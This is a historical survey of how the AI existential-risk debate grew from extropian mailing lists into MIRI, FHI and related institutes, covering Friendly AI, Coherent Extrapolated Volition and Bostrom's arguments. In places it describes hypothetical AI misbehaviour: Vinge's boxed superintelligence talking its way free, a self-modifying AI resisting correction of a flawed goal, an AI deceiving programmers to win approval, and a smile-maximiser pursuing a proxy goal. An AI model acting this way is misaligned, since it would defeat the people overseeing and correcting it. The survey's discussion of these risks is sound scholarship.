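# The institutions, forums and donors behind the early debate on existential risk from AI

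## The debate before it had institutions

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Scientists and novelists had raised this possibility long before anyone studied it professionally. Between about 1991 and 2016, a small set of research organisations, internet forums and private donors turned it into a research subject. Many of the people involved knew one another, and several of the most influential first met on a mailing list. Participants also wrote much of the surviving history, so it often matters who wrote a given account.

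### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The term covers an asteroid strike that would kill everyone on Earth, but not a war that would kill millions and leave the survivors able to rebuild.

The risk that AI will wipe out humanity is speculative, meaning that people argue for it by reasoning about future systems. There are no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood, whereas astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike by counting craters. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls most thinking about human-level AI before 2000 speculative because the early writers had neither a formal framework nor observations to support such large claims. Burden nonetheless credits them with a profound influence on those who came later.

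A superintelligence is a mind much more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. A system that outdid the best mathematicians, generals and novelists would qualify. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not a superintelligence because it could only play chess. An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of self-improvements that begins once a machine can design better machines. For example, an AI that can program writes a better AI programmer, which then writes an even better one.

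Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. Someone who arranges to be frozen at death, in the hope that later medicine will revive them and cure ageing, is acting on that view. Transhumanism belongs to this history because transhumanists ran the forums where the early debate on AI risk took place, though nothing in the view itself implies that AI is dangerous.

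### From Good to Vinge

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the intelligence explosion its name. In 1959 he wrote that a good enough machine could be used to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His best-known paper on the idea was based on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, and he amended the draft in May 1964, according to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The paper appeared in a volume with a 1965 copyright, though some citations give 1966.

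Burden quotes the argument, which is only a few lines long. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

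That proviso has made Good look more worried than he was. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and it mentions control only in a subordinate clause. Good gave control more attention in 1970. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980, and he called for an association to take up the matter, but nobody founded one in time.

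Good's reasoning also leaves out how fast machines would improve. Even if a machine can design a better one, the next improvement may come slowly, and the one after it may be harder. Much of the later dispute was about this rate of improvement.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, took up the argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity", a point where existing models of the world stop working. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for runaway technological progress, though he apparently wasn't thinking of superhuman intelligence. Vinge considered such intelligence the essence of the Singularity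 and saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge's main addition to Good's argument was alarm. He complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences, said that an ultraintelligent machine would not be anyone's tool, and named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome. He then considered the ways to avoid the danger and rejected each.

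Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would last about half a minute for the captors, and within a few such years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Vinge thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the unrestricted machines. He expected competition to defeat a legal ban too, because a ban would only ensure that someone else got the technology first.

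These arguments rest on analogy and incentive. They may be good, but no observation available in 1993 could have settled them, and Vinge himself described a future in which they would not apply. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, hardware would stop improving well short of the brain's computing power and there would be no runaway. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil accepted the forecast of a singularity and was cheerful about it. Burden reports that the astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at or even beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe".

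### The argument moves to mailing lists

When Vinge spoke, the people most likely to take him seriously were already talking to each other on the extropians mailing list, which began in 1991 among transhumanists connected with the Extropy Institute in California. Subscribers discussed AI, nanotechnology, freezing the dead, and "uploading", the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Their messages were archived.

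Robin Hanson, who had worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA and later became an economist, joined the list in its first year, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosophy student, joined in 1995. By then or soon afterwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager, was among its most active advocates of the Singularity. Bostrom later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Hanson started the blog from which the forum LessWrong grew.

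Some of the same people met in person at gatherings of the Foresight Institute, the Californian organisation that Drexler had co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology. At one in May 2000, Yudkowsky talked with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel about an organisation devoted to AI. The three founded the Singularity Institute that year, on 27 July according to *Timeline of AI safety*, a community wiki.

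Two offshoots of this milieu suited different temperaments. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, because they wanted a more mature and academically respectable transhumanism than the extropians list usually offered. Bostrom wrote its *Transhumanist FAQ* with suggestions from more than fifty people. In February 2000 Yudkowsky opened a list called SL4, short for "shock level four", the top level of his scale for ranking ideas about the future by how much they startle people. Superintelligence was at that level, and the list was for people whom it no longer startled, so they could skip the question of whether it was possible and argue about what would follow. This saved a great deal of time, but it also left out the people least likely to share the premise.

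One advantage of a mailing list over a journal was speed. Good's paper took about two years from first draft to print. On 11 September 1998, Hanson complained on the extropians list that discussions of the singularity kept falling apart. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, disagreed about an hour and a half later, and Hanson (1998) replied in the same thread seventy minutes after that.

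Contributors needed neither a degree nor a finished argument. One subscriber apologised for a badly organised message written in a single pass, explaining that he would never have sent it if he had waited to improve it. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge said he liked this remark because the urge to polish nearly froze him. This openness mattered a good deal for a subject with no journals or departments, since it let a novelist, an economist and a school-age autodidact work on the same problem in public. But no editor or referee could make writers answer objections or keep a discussion on topic.

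### The 1998 exchange on Vinge's singularity

Hanson, by then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, tried to make the debate more disciplined. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody stayed on one point long enough to examine it. He therefore chose Vinge's version and asked 34 people to criticise it in no more than 1,500 words each, as he told the extropians list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998). Thirteen did, and Vinge answered all of them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone on the list could join the discussion.

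Hanson sent invitations well beyond the list, to Good himself, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. None of these five was among the thirteen who commented. The commenters included three science-fiction writers and critics, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and a good number of list regulars, among them Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson. Invitations go unanswered for many reasons, so the absence of those five is weak evidence of what established scientists thought, but the comments do show who was willing to spend time on the question in 1998.

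Much of the disagreement concerned speed. Max More, the philosopher who led the extropians, had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he expected a "Surge" and no singularity. A superintelligence would still need money and experiments, and it would have to work with slow human organisations. Hanson went for the gap in Good's argument. Enthusiasts, he said, picture an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter, and they assume that the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves. The arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Suppose the first improvement takes a month. The second then takes 1/1.01 months, the third 1/1.01², and the whole endless series adds up to

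1 / (1 − 1/1.01) = 101 months.

If every improvement were equally hard, intelligence would become infinite in about eight and a half years. If each were instead 1% harder than the one before, every step would take a full month, and intelligence would grow by 1% a month, doubling roughly every six years. If the difficulty rose faster than that, growth would slow. Hanson thought that easy gains usually come first, as they do in schooling and factory work. He pointed out that computers had made engineers far more productive without speeding up the improvement of computer chips.

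When the open discussion began, Hanson (1998) again treated the pace of change as the central remaining issue, in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*. He took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he offered two counterexamples. Economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power for the effect to show. Hanson granted that this was possible but calculated that even an economy dominated by computers might double only every two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Neither could refute the other, but both said what their views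 depended on, which most discussion of the singularity did not do.

Bostrom, Nielsen and Hanson all objected to Vinge's claim that the world after the Singularity would be "unknowable". They argued that some predictions would still hold, because physical limits would constrain a superintelligence, and so would economic logic if there were several of them. Hanson added that the word had become an excuse to stop thinking. Vinge kept his intuition but conceded that he had no decisive argument for it, and instead made the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before.

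Few of the thirteen said much about danger, and the two who said most about a superintelligence's goals disagreed sharply. Bostrom held that a superintelligence would keep whatever values its makers gave it, barring a serious mistake. He thought a highly intelligent machine could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches. Yudkowsky, still in his teens, declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity. He believed a superintelligence would work out what was truly good better than people could, and he called it a hideously bad idea to give an AI arbitrary goals. Vinge found this view attractive but distrusted it. He observed that many successful ideologies have claimed that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true. He feared an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence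 would win outright, and each taking greater chances as the end approached. He hoped for a slow transition, or "soft takeoff", because he thought it would be much safer.

He did not expect one. In a message of 15 September that Finney and colleagues include, he ranked the scenarios and put a very fast or "hard" takeoff first. He put second a future with no singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software. He had sketched that failure in his reply to More, where he noted that if the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, each thousandfold gain in hardware adds no more than the last. That he could rate two such different futures as the most likely suggests how little the evidence constrained anybody.

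The next day Hanson (1998) gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle" in *Singularity: Vinge responds*. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific enough concept to hold people's attention, but now believed Vinge meant only that big changes would follow superhuman minds. Vinge had dramatic opinions on timing and speed, but Hanson thought he was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them. Hanson had wanted to test a theory, but Yudkowsky had seen no point in the restriction to begin with, because he thought they were discussing a fact about the Earth. In a message in the 11 September thread, under the heading *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, the writer replied to Hanson that Vinge had noticed the Singularity and had not invented it. The writer was almost certainly Yudkowsky, since he mentions "my description of a seed AI" (Yudkowsky's term for a program that can improve itself).

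The comments were eventually published as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*. A library record lists eight authors, not including Yudkowsky. In 1998, though, nobody had the job of continuing the argument after the two weeks ended. Such jobs came with the organisations founded from 2000 onwards. Most of the founding years given here come from *Timeline of AI safety*, which dates the launch of the Cambridge centre to 2013, a year after its founders announced it.

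| Body | Founded | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | California |
| Extropy Institute | 1991 | California |
| World Transhumanist Association | 1998 | Online |
| Singularity Institute (later MIRI) | 2000 | Atlanta, Georgia |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Oxford |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Cambridge, England |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Boston area, Massachusetts |
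| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | Berkeley, California |

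## Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute's changing mission

The founders of the Singularity Institute meant to build a superintelligence themselves. In its annual tax filing, Form 990, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It kept this wording from 2000 to 2006, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page that Issa Rice started. Yudkowsky, who was 20 when the institute was founded in July 2000, did the research. Brian and Sabine Atkins, internet entrepreneurs, provided the first funding.

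When the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, it announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". Its staff would design, develop and teach a "seed AI", which would become the first AI to surpass the human level. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* reproduces the announcement. Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, told a mailing list that the world had moved "just a little closer to the horizon". That July the institute began work on Flare, a programming language for AI, but cancelled the project in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky reported that the institute still needed an executive director and bright programmers.

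The documents suggest that the institute turned gradually from speeding AI up to addressing its risks, and that the change began before 2005, the year it moved from Georgia to California and the date popular histories often give. In 1998 Yudkowsky had trusted a superintelligence to work out what was good. At some point between 2000 and 2003 he realised that it would not necessarily follow human morality, and he later called this realisation his "naturalistic awakening". The word "Friendly" already appears in the institute's return for 2000 (which it would have filed in 2001), and by June 2001 he was writing that the future of humanity was at stake. Yet in 2007 the institute still gave its purpose as developing such a machine, and it did not change the wording to developing the "theory and particulars" of one until 2010. For much of its first decade, then, the institute both feared superintelligence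 and intended to build one. These positions are compatible, because people who fear superintelligence have a reason to build it first if somebody is going to build it anyway.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how to give such a machine good goals. By "Friendly AI" he meant an AI that, once it can make plans in the real world, benefits people and does not harm them, however much it later improves. A designer therefore cannot rely on the machine being unintelligent or believing something false, because it will outgrow both, and the cautious assumption is that nobody will be able to restrain it by force.

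Yudkowsky argued that a Friendly AI would have to work out the right action for itself, because nobody can write out the right action for every possible situation. He thought this was almost part of the definition of intelligence. The obvious alternative is a list of rules, headed by a ban on killing people. Yudkowsky saw the appeal of a ban without exceptions, since somebody might misuse any exception. But he asked whether a doctor is unfriendly who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient at the patient's informed request. He also imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side causes them. A programmer who wrote "keep right" into a traffic controller would be building in a guess. Given the goal of fewer accidents instead, a Friendly controller could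 check that guess and send cars to whichever side turned out to be safer.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might turn the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminate humanity in the process. He answered that this story alarms people because they can see at once that such an AI is unfriendly. He argued that an AI that fully understood how their minds make that judgement could make it too. This reply is incomplete, because an AI could understand the judgement without caring about it, and still have no goal except the proof.

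The rest of the design therefore concerned the machine's goals. Yudkowsky gave it one top-level goal, Friendliness, and had it value everything else only as a means to that goal. It would protect itself or gather resources only to the extent that doing so helped people. Yudkowsky thought that writers who expected an AI to rebel against its makers were projecting onto it the selfishness and resentment that evolution had given humans.

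The same structure explains how goals could survive when the machine rewrites its own code, because the machine judges each proposed change by its current goals. Suppose it considers becoming a version that cares about chess instead of people. That version would do less for people, so the machine rejects the change. But this reasoning also protects a mistaken goal, so if the programmers had made an error, the machine would have a reason to resist their attempts to fix it.

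Yudkowsky's answer was "external reference semantics", in which the machine treats the goal in its memory as a rough description of something outside itself. What the programmers tell it about Friendliness then counts as evidence that can be wrong, so the machine has a reason to accept corrections. It should also ask what led the programmers to their moral opinions, so that it can discount any prejudice, and remember that the fallible people who designed it might have made a typing error. Yudkowsky even held that if a later researcher wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, a perfect Friendly AI would redesign itself to match.

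Nobody could yet run this outline as a program. It described how the goal in the machine should relate to the thing outside, but not how to point the machine at the right thing. The programmers' approval is also outside the machine, and a machine that aimed at it could get it by deceiving them.

### A machine told to make people smile

The best-known illustration of this problem comes from Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed in 2001 that superintelligent machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and make that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might cover everything within its reach with microscopic pictures of smiling faces.

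Suppose the programmers train the machine on photographs, some of smiling people and some not. It learns a rule that separates the two groups, but many rules would do so, including one that picks out happy people and one that picks out a certain arrangement of curves. While the machine is weak, it behaves the same way under either rule, because it can get smiles only by making people happy, such as by telling a joke or curing a toothache. A more powerful machine could get smiles more easily by fixing people's facial muscles in a grin or manufacturing tiny artificial faces. The programmers could have tested the weak machine for years without seeing any sign of this.

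Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would never confuse a tiny drawing with a person, since people today can easily tell them apart. The machine probably could tell the difference, but Yudkowsky was worried about which of the two it would try to produce, and being able to distinguish them does not settle that. Even a machine that counted only real human smiles could produce them by manipulating people's facial muscles, or by giving people a drug that keeps them cheerful against their will.

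Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, introduced in a 1942 story, are an attempt to prevent such outcomes. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Further laws could forbid touching people's faces or using drugs, but each would rule out only one method, and a machine cleverer than the lawmaker could look for another. Asimov based many of his plots on the ways the laws went wrong. Friendly AI was supposed to produce a machine whose goals would not lead it to freeze people's faces.

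Friendly AI also differed from machine ethics, an academic field that developed in the 2000s and mostly studies how machines can make acceptable moral choices. One example is whether a care robot may tell a patient a white lie to cheer them up. If the robot chooses badly, engineers can correct it and try again. Yudkowsky was concerned with machines that rewrite themselves and might become too powerful to correct after one serious mistake.

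### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

A designer who could give a machine any goal would still have to choose one. Yudkowsky suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the first superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people were better placed to decide. He wrote the paper around May 2004 and first called it "Collective Volition".

He explained the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would ask for B if he knew more, and a helpful machine should give him B. "Extrapolating" someone's wishes means predicting what they would want after corrections like this one. Yudkowsky's other corrections were to consider what people would want if they thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". Under the second of these, a smoker who wishes they had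 no craving for cigarettes would count as someone without the craving.

Yudkowsky proposed to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, giving no special weight to the programmers' own. His moral reason was that programmers who wrote in their own morality would fix it in place permanently. If the ancient Greeks had done this, he argued, the world would still have slavery. His political reason was that if the machine served only its builders, everyone else would have a reason to fight over who built it.

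The machine should mostly hold back where people's extrapolated wishes conflict. It acts when a great many people would want the same thing and few would strongly object. In the smile case, hardly anyone who understood the plan would agree to a permanent grin, so the machine would not impose one. The more narrowly an action would steer the future, the more agreement it needs, and Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block an action than to approve one. He called the procedure an "initial dynamic" because people's extrapolated wishes might include replacing it.

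How much such a machine would do depends on why people disagree. The Dexters and the Sinisters would settle their quarrel once they saw the accident figures, because they already wanted the same thing. Extrapolation would uncover a great deal of agreement if most moral conflict is like theirs, but the machine would have little to act on if people who knew all the facts would still want different things. Yudkowsky did not show which is true, and it is hard to think of a test. He also had no method for calculating what people would want. The result might depend on the order in which the imagined people learn the facts, so there may be no single answer. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he wrote that the paper should not become "dreadfully obsolete" until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight.

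### A small institute with a large conference

For years the institute had few staff and relied heavily on volunteers. It appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004, and larger gifts, including Peter Thiel's, let it expand from 2006. Michael Vassar became president in 2009. Late that year an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, found that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, and the institute made her its chief compliance officer. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the tax filings, lists total spending of $644,669 for 2010, so the stolen money equaled nearly a fifth of that year's spending. In 2011 the institute's offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

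The institute's staff did not all agree about the danger. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. He became the institute's director of research in 2007, and in 2008 the institute helped to start OpenCog, his open project to build general AI. In October 2010 he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The idea was that an advanced AI would very probably wipe out humanity unless its makers had first proved it safe. Goertzel thought that nobody at the institute had made a proper case for this, and he expected people to learn how to make AI safe by building early versions and studying them.

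The institute published little, so outsiders could not easily judge its theoretical work. Between 2005 and 2007 Yudkowsky worked with Marcello Herreshoff, Nick Hay and Peter de Blanc on how a machine could reason about itself. They studied Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a system of proof can prove about its own reliability. This limit matters for a machine deciding whether to trust its successor. Almost none of this work appeared in print. One reason the institute gave was that it did not want to speed up research on general AI before safety research had made matching progress. In March 2012 it counted more peer-reviewed publications due that year than it had published from 2001 to 2011.

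The institute, by then called MIRI, went further in November 2018 and made non-disclosure the default for its research. Keeping a result private makes sense if it would help others build dangerous machines, but secrecy shuts out critics who might find mistakes, as one LessWrong reader had complained years earlier. It also leaves donors to take progress on trust. MIRI's 2019 fundraiser brought in $601,120, down from $951,817 the year before, and MIRI listed the unpublished research as one of several causes, along with the state of the cryptocurrency market. In December 2020 it reported that some of the research it had begun in 2017 was going more slowly than expected.

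The Singularity Summit, by contrast, was open to the public. The institute organised the first with Ray Kurzweil and Thiel at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. It held one every year until 2012, in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York. It began charging admission in 2008, and the 2010 summit made a surplus. Speakers included Kurzweil, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Peter Norvig, co-author of a leading AI textbook. Many people came to hear optimistic predictions about the future, and the institute used the summits to raise money and find researchers for its work on the risks.

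The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put attendance at about 1,000. The plan's three strategies were to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, find more people and money, and run the organisation better. The third included some very basic measures, such as listing board members on the institute's website, publishing audited accounts and arranging credit for times when it struggled to make payroll. The institute hoped to find researchers through LessWrong and at events such as the Mathematical Olympiad, and planned to hire two more full-time researchers if yearly donations rose by $500,000. It also wanted another organisation to take over its rationality training so that it could concentrate on research.

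The plan does not include building a superintelligence, but the institute had not entirely given up that ambition. According to notes of a conversation with the staff in February 2011, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2011) hosts, Yudkowsky would attend a conference on general AI to make connections for a team that might build a Friendly AI "down the line". For the time being he was writing two books on rationality.

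### The new name and the old clause

Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011, became executive director that November and began making the institute more professional. That work was still under way when GiveWell, a charity evaluator, published a critical appraisal of the institute in May 2012. In December, Singularity University, a separate Californian organisation, announced that it had acquired the Summit. The sale included the Singularity Institute's name.

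Sources disagree on when the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 2012 in its overview and 30 January 2013 in its detailed entries, while MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* puts the end of the old name in February 2013. All three dates would fit a sale in December, an announcement in late January and a changeover in the following days. ProPublica's summary shows income from asset sales of $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, but does not itemise it. The sale to Singularity University probably accounts for part of it. Income from programmes, which had come largely from the Summit, fell from $295,086 to $1,203.

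A new statement of purpose came with the new name. These are the versions that the *Timeline* takes from the tax returns:

| Tax year | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | Develop safe, stable and self-modifying artificial general intelligence |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community, and improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology |
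| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, public awareness and advice and, "as necessary", by building it |

In 2000 the institute's whole purpose was to build an AI, but by 2013 this was the last item on a list of aims, to be done only if need be. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, repeats the 2013 wording almost exactly, except that MIRI now offers advice to "researchers, leasers and laypeople" where it once advised leaders. Staff evidently copy the text from one year to the next. The returns are therefore only a rough guide to when the institute's aims changed, since an old aim can stay on the form long after the institute has stopped pursuing it.

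### From research to a call for a halt

After the Summit sale, MIRI cut back its public outreach and concentrated on mathematics, which led to its 2014 technical agenda. It kept to research for about a decade. In 2023, its leaders decided that their remaining hope was to persuade governments and the public.

Yudkowsky responded in *Time* magazine on 29 March 2023 to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He argued that six months was far too short and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted states to cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI. Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive that year, and in January 2024 MIRI announced that it now put policy and communication before technical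 research. It wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems much better.

MIRI's staff and spending changed accordingly. In April 2024 it started a technical governance team, at first with two people. One of the team's papers is about how countries could verify that others are keeping an agreement on AI development. In June 2024 the group that had worked on the mathematics of agents left to continue independently. MIRI's tax return for 2024 lists 28 employees over the year and two programmes, governance research and outreach, which together cost just over $5 million. MIRI was funding itself largely from its reserves. According to ProPublica, it took in $1.5 million and spent $6.5 million in 2024, and ended the year with net assets of $15.2 million, about half the figure for 2021.

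Yudkowsky had once opposed this kind of policy. In the contents list of *Creating Friendly AI*, he put minus signs next to "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" (giving up the technology) and a plus sign next to "Selective Support" (favouring the safer projects). Selective support makes sense if a safe project has a fair chance of finishing first. By 2023 he no longer thought one did, although he still believed that humanity might get only one attempt.

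He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. They point out that no programmer writes the goals of a modern AI system. A company trains the system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it will pursue once it is far more capable. In the smile case somebody had at least chosen smiles as the goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made with present methods to pursue a goal that nobody chose, and to kill everyone in the process.

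The argument is weaker if such systems improve slowly enough for people to notice and correct bad goals. Hanson and Vinge disagreed about much the same question of speed in 1998. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence everywhere. Yudkowsky had helped found the institute 25 years earlier to pursue a project that such a ban would have outlawed.

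## Existential risk as an academic subject at Oxford and Cambridge

The Singularity Institute worked outside the universities. Nick Bostrom, who had debated superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in 1998, brought the study of the danger from AI into a university by treating it as one part of a larger subject, existential risk. He set out this subject in a 2002 paper, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford to study it.

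### More than extinction

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global. It is "endurable" if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. He defined an existential risk as one where an "adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating ..." or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

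The definition covers more than extinction because of its last clause. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible, but he classed it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. A similar regime might look much the same after ten years, but if it ruled the whole world and had surveillance good enough to prevent every revolt, it might last forever. That would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people went on living under it.

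Global catastrophic risk is a wider category. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that a disaster that killed ten million people would qualify, and one that killed ten thousand would not. A severe influenza pandemic could therefore be a global catastrophe without threatening humanity's long-term future. Other writers often use "existential risk" to mean only human extinction. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did so on its website, according to *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank with transhumanist roots.

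Judging that humanity has lost its potential requires some idea of a good future, and Bostrom's was transhumanist. He counted "technological arrest", in which people never become posthuman, as an existential disaster. By that standard, a peaceful world that kept the technology of 2002 for a million years would be a disaster, though many people might be glad to live in it. In 2013 he changed the wording to the loss of potential for "desirable future development", which still requires a judgment about what is desirable.

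Bostrom had presented an early version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, and he thanked Robin Hanson and Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, for their comments. He complained that scholars had done more work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risk. AI did not yet dominate the subject. In his rough ranking of the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, a badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could help people manage other dangers. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%, and said that this was his subjective opinion.

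### The argument from future lives

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argued that even a very small reduction in existential risk could be worth more than almost any other good deed. The argument has six premises:

1. Humanity could have a very long future. Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and at least a billion people could live on it at any one time.
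2. A good life is worth as much in the distant future as it is today.
3. If humanity dies out, the good lives that people would otherwise have lived are part of the loss.
4. An existential catastrophe would destroy all or most of the value of that future.
5. The value of reducing a risk is the size of the possible loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability.
6. People today can reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe, at least slightly.

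If a life lasts a hundred years, the number of future lives is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives.

One-millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸. Reducing the risk by that much is therefore worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

which is a hundred million, more than the population of Germany. Bostrom considered 10¹⁶ a low estimate. If people settled other star systems and minds could run on computers, he put the figure at 10⁵² or more. He drew the practical conclusion that he had already reached in 2002, a rule of thumb he called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster.

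One objection is that the multiplication gives absurd results when the probabilities are tiny. With 10⁵² lives at stake, a project with one chance in 10⁴⁰ of preventing extinction would be worth a trillion lives, so it would beat any ordinary charity. Bostrom wrote about this problem in a 2009 dialogue on "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle that Yudkowsky had named. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises Pascal an enormous reward in return for his wallet. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can raise the reward until handing over the wallet looks like a good bet.

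The usual reply is that existential risk is not tiny. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, estimated it at one in six over the next century in *The Precipice* (2020). But the argument depends on how much a particular donation or research project changes the risk. Even if the risk is large, a donation or project might barely reduce it, or might even increase it.

Other critics reject the third premise. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality favours making existing people happy but is neutral about creating new happy people. On his view, extinction is terrible mainly because of the people it kills. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ would save 80 lives on average instead of a hundred million.

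Defenders answer with an argument from Derek Parfit, the Oxford moral philosopher. If the present generation uses up the world's resources, that choice will also affect who meets whom and which children they have. The people living badly two hundred years later would never have existed if their ancestors had been more careful, so it seems nobody has wronged them. Most people find this hard to accept and conclude that future people must count in some way. But someone can believe that we owe something to whoever will exist and still deny that it is a loss if nobody does. Bostrom also suggested that people have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. This is a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on possible people, but it does not provide a number of lives to multiply.

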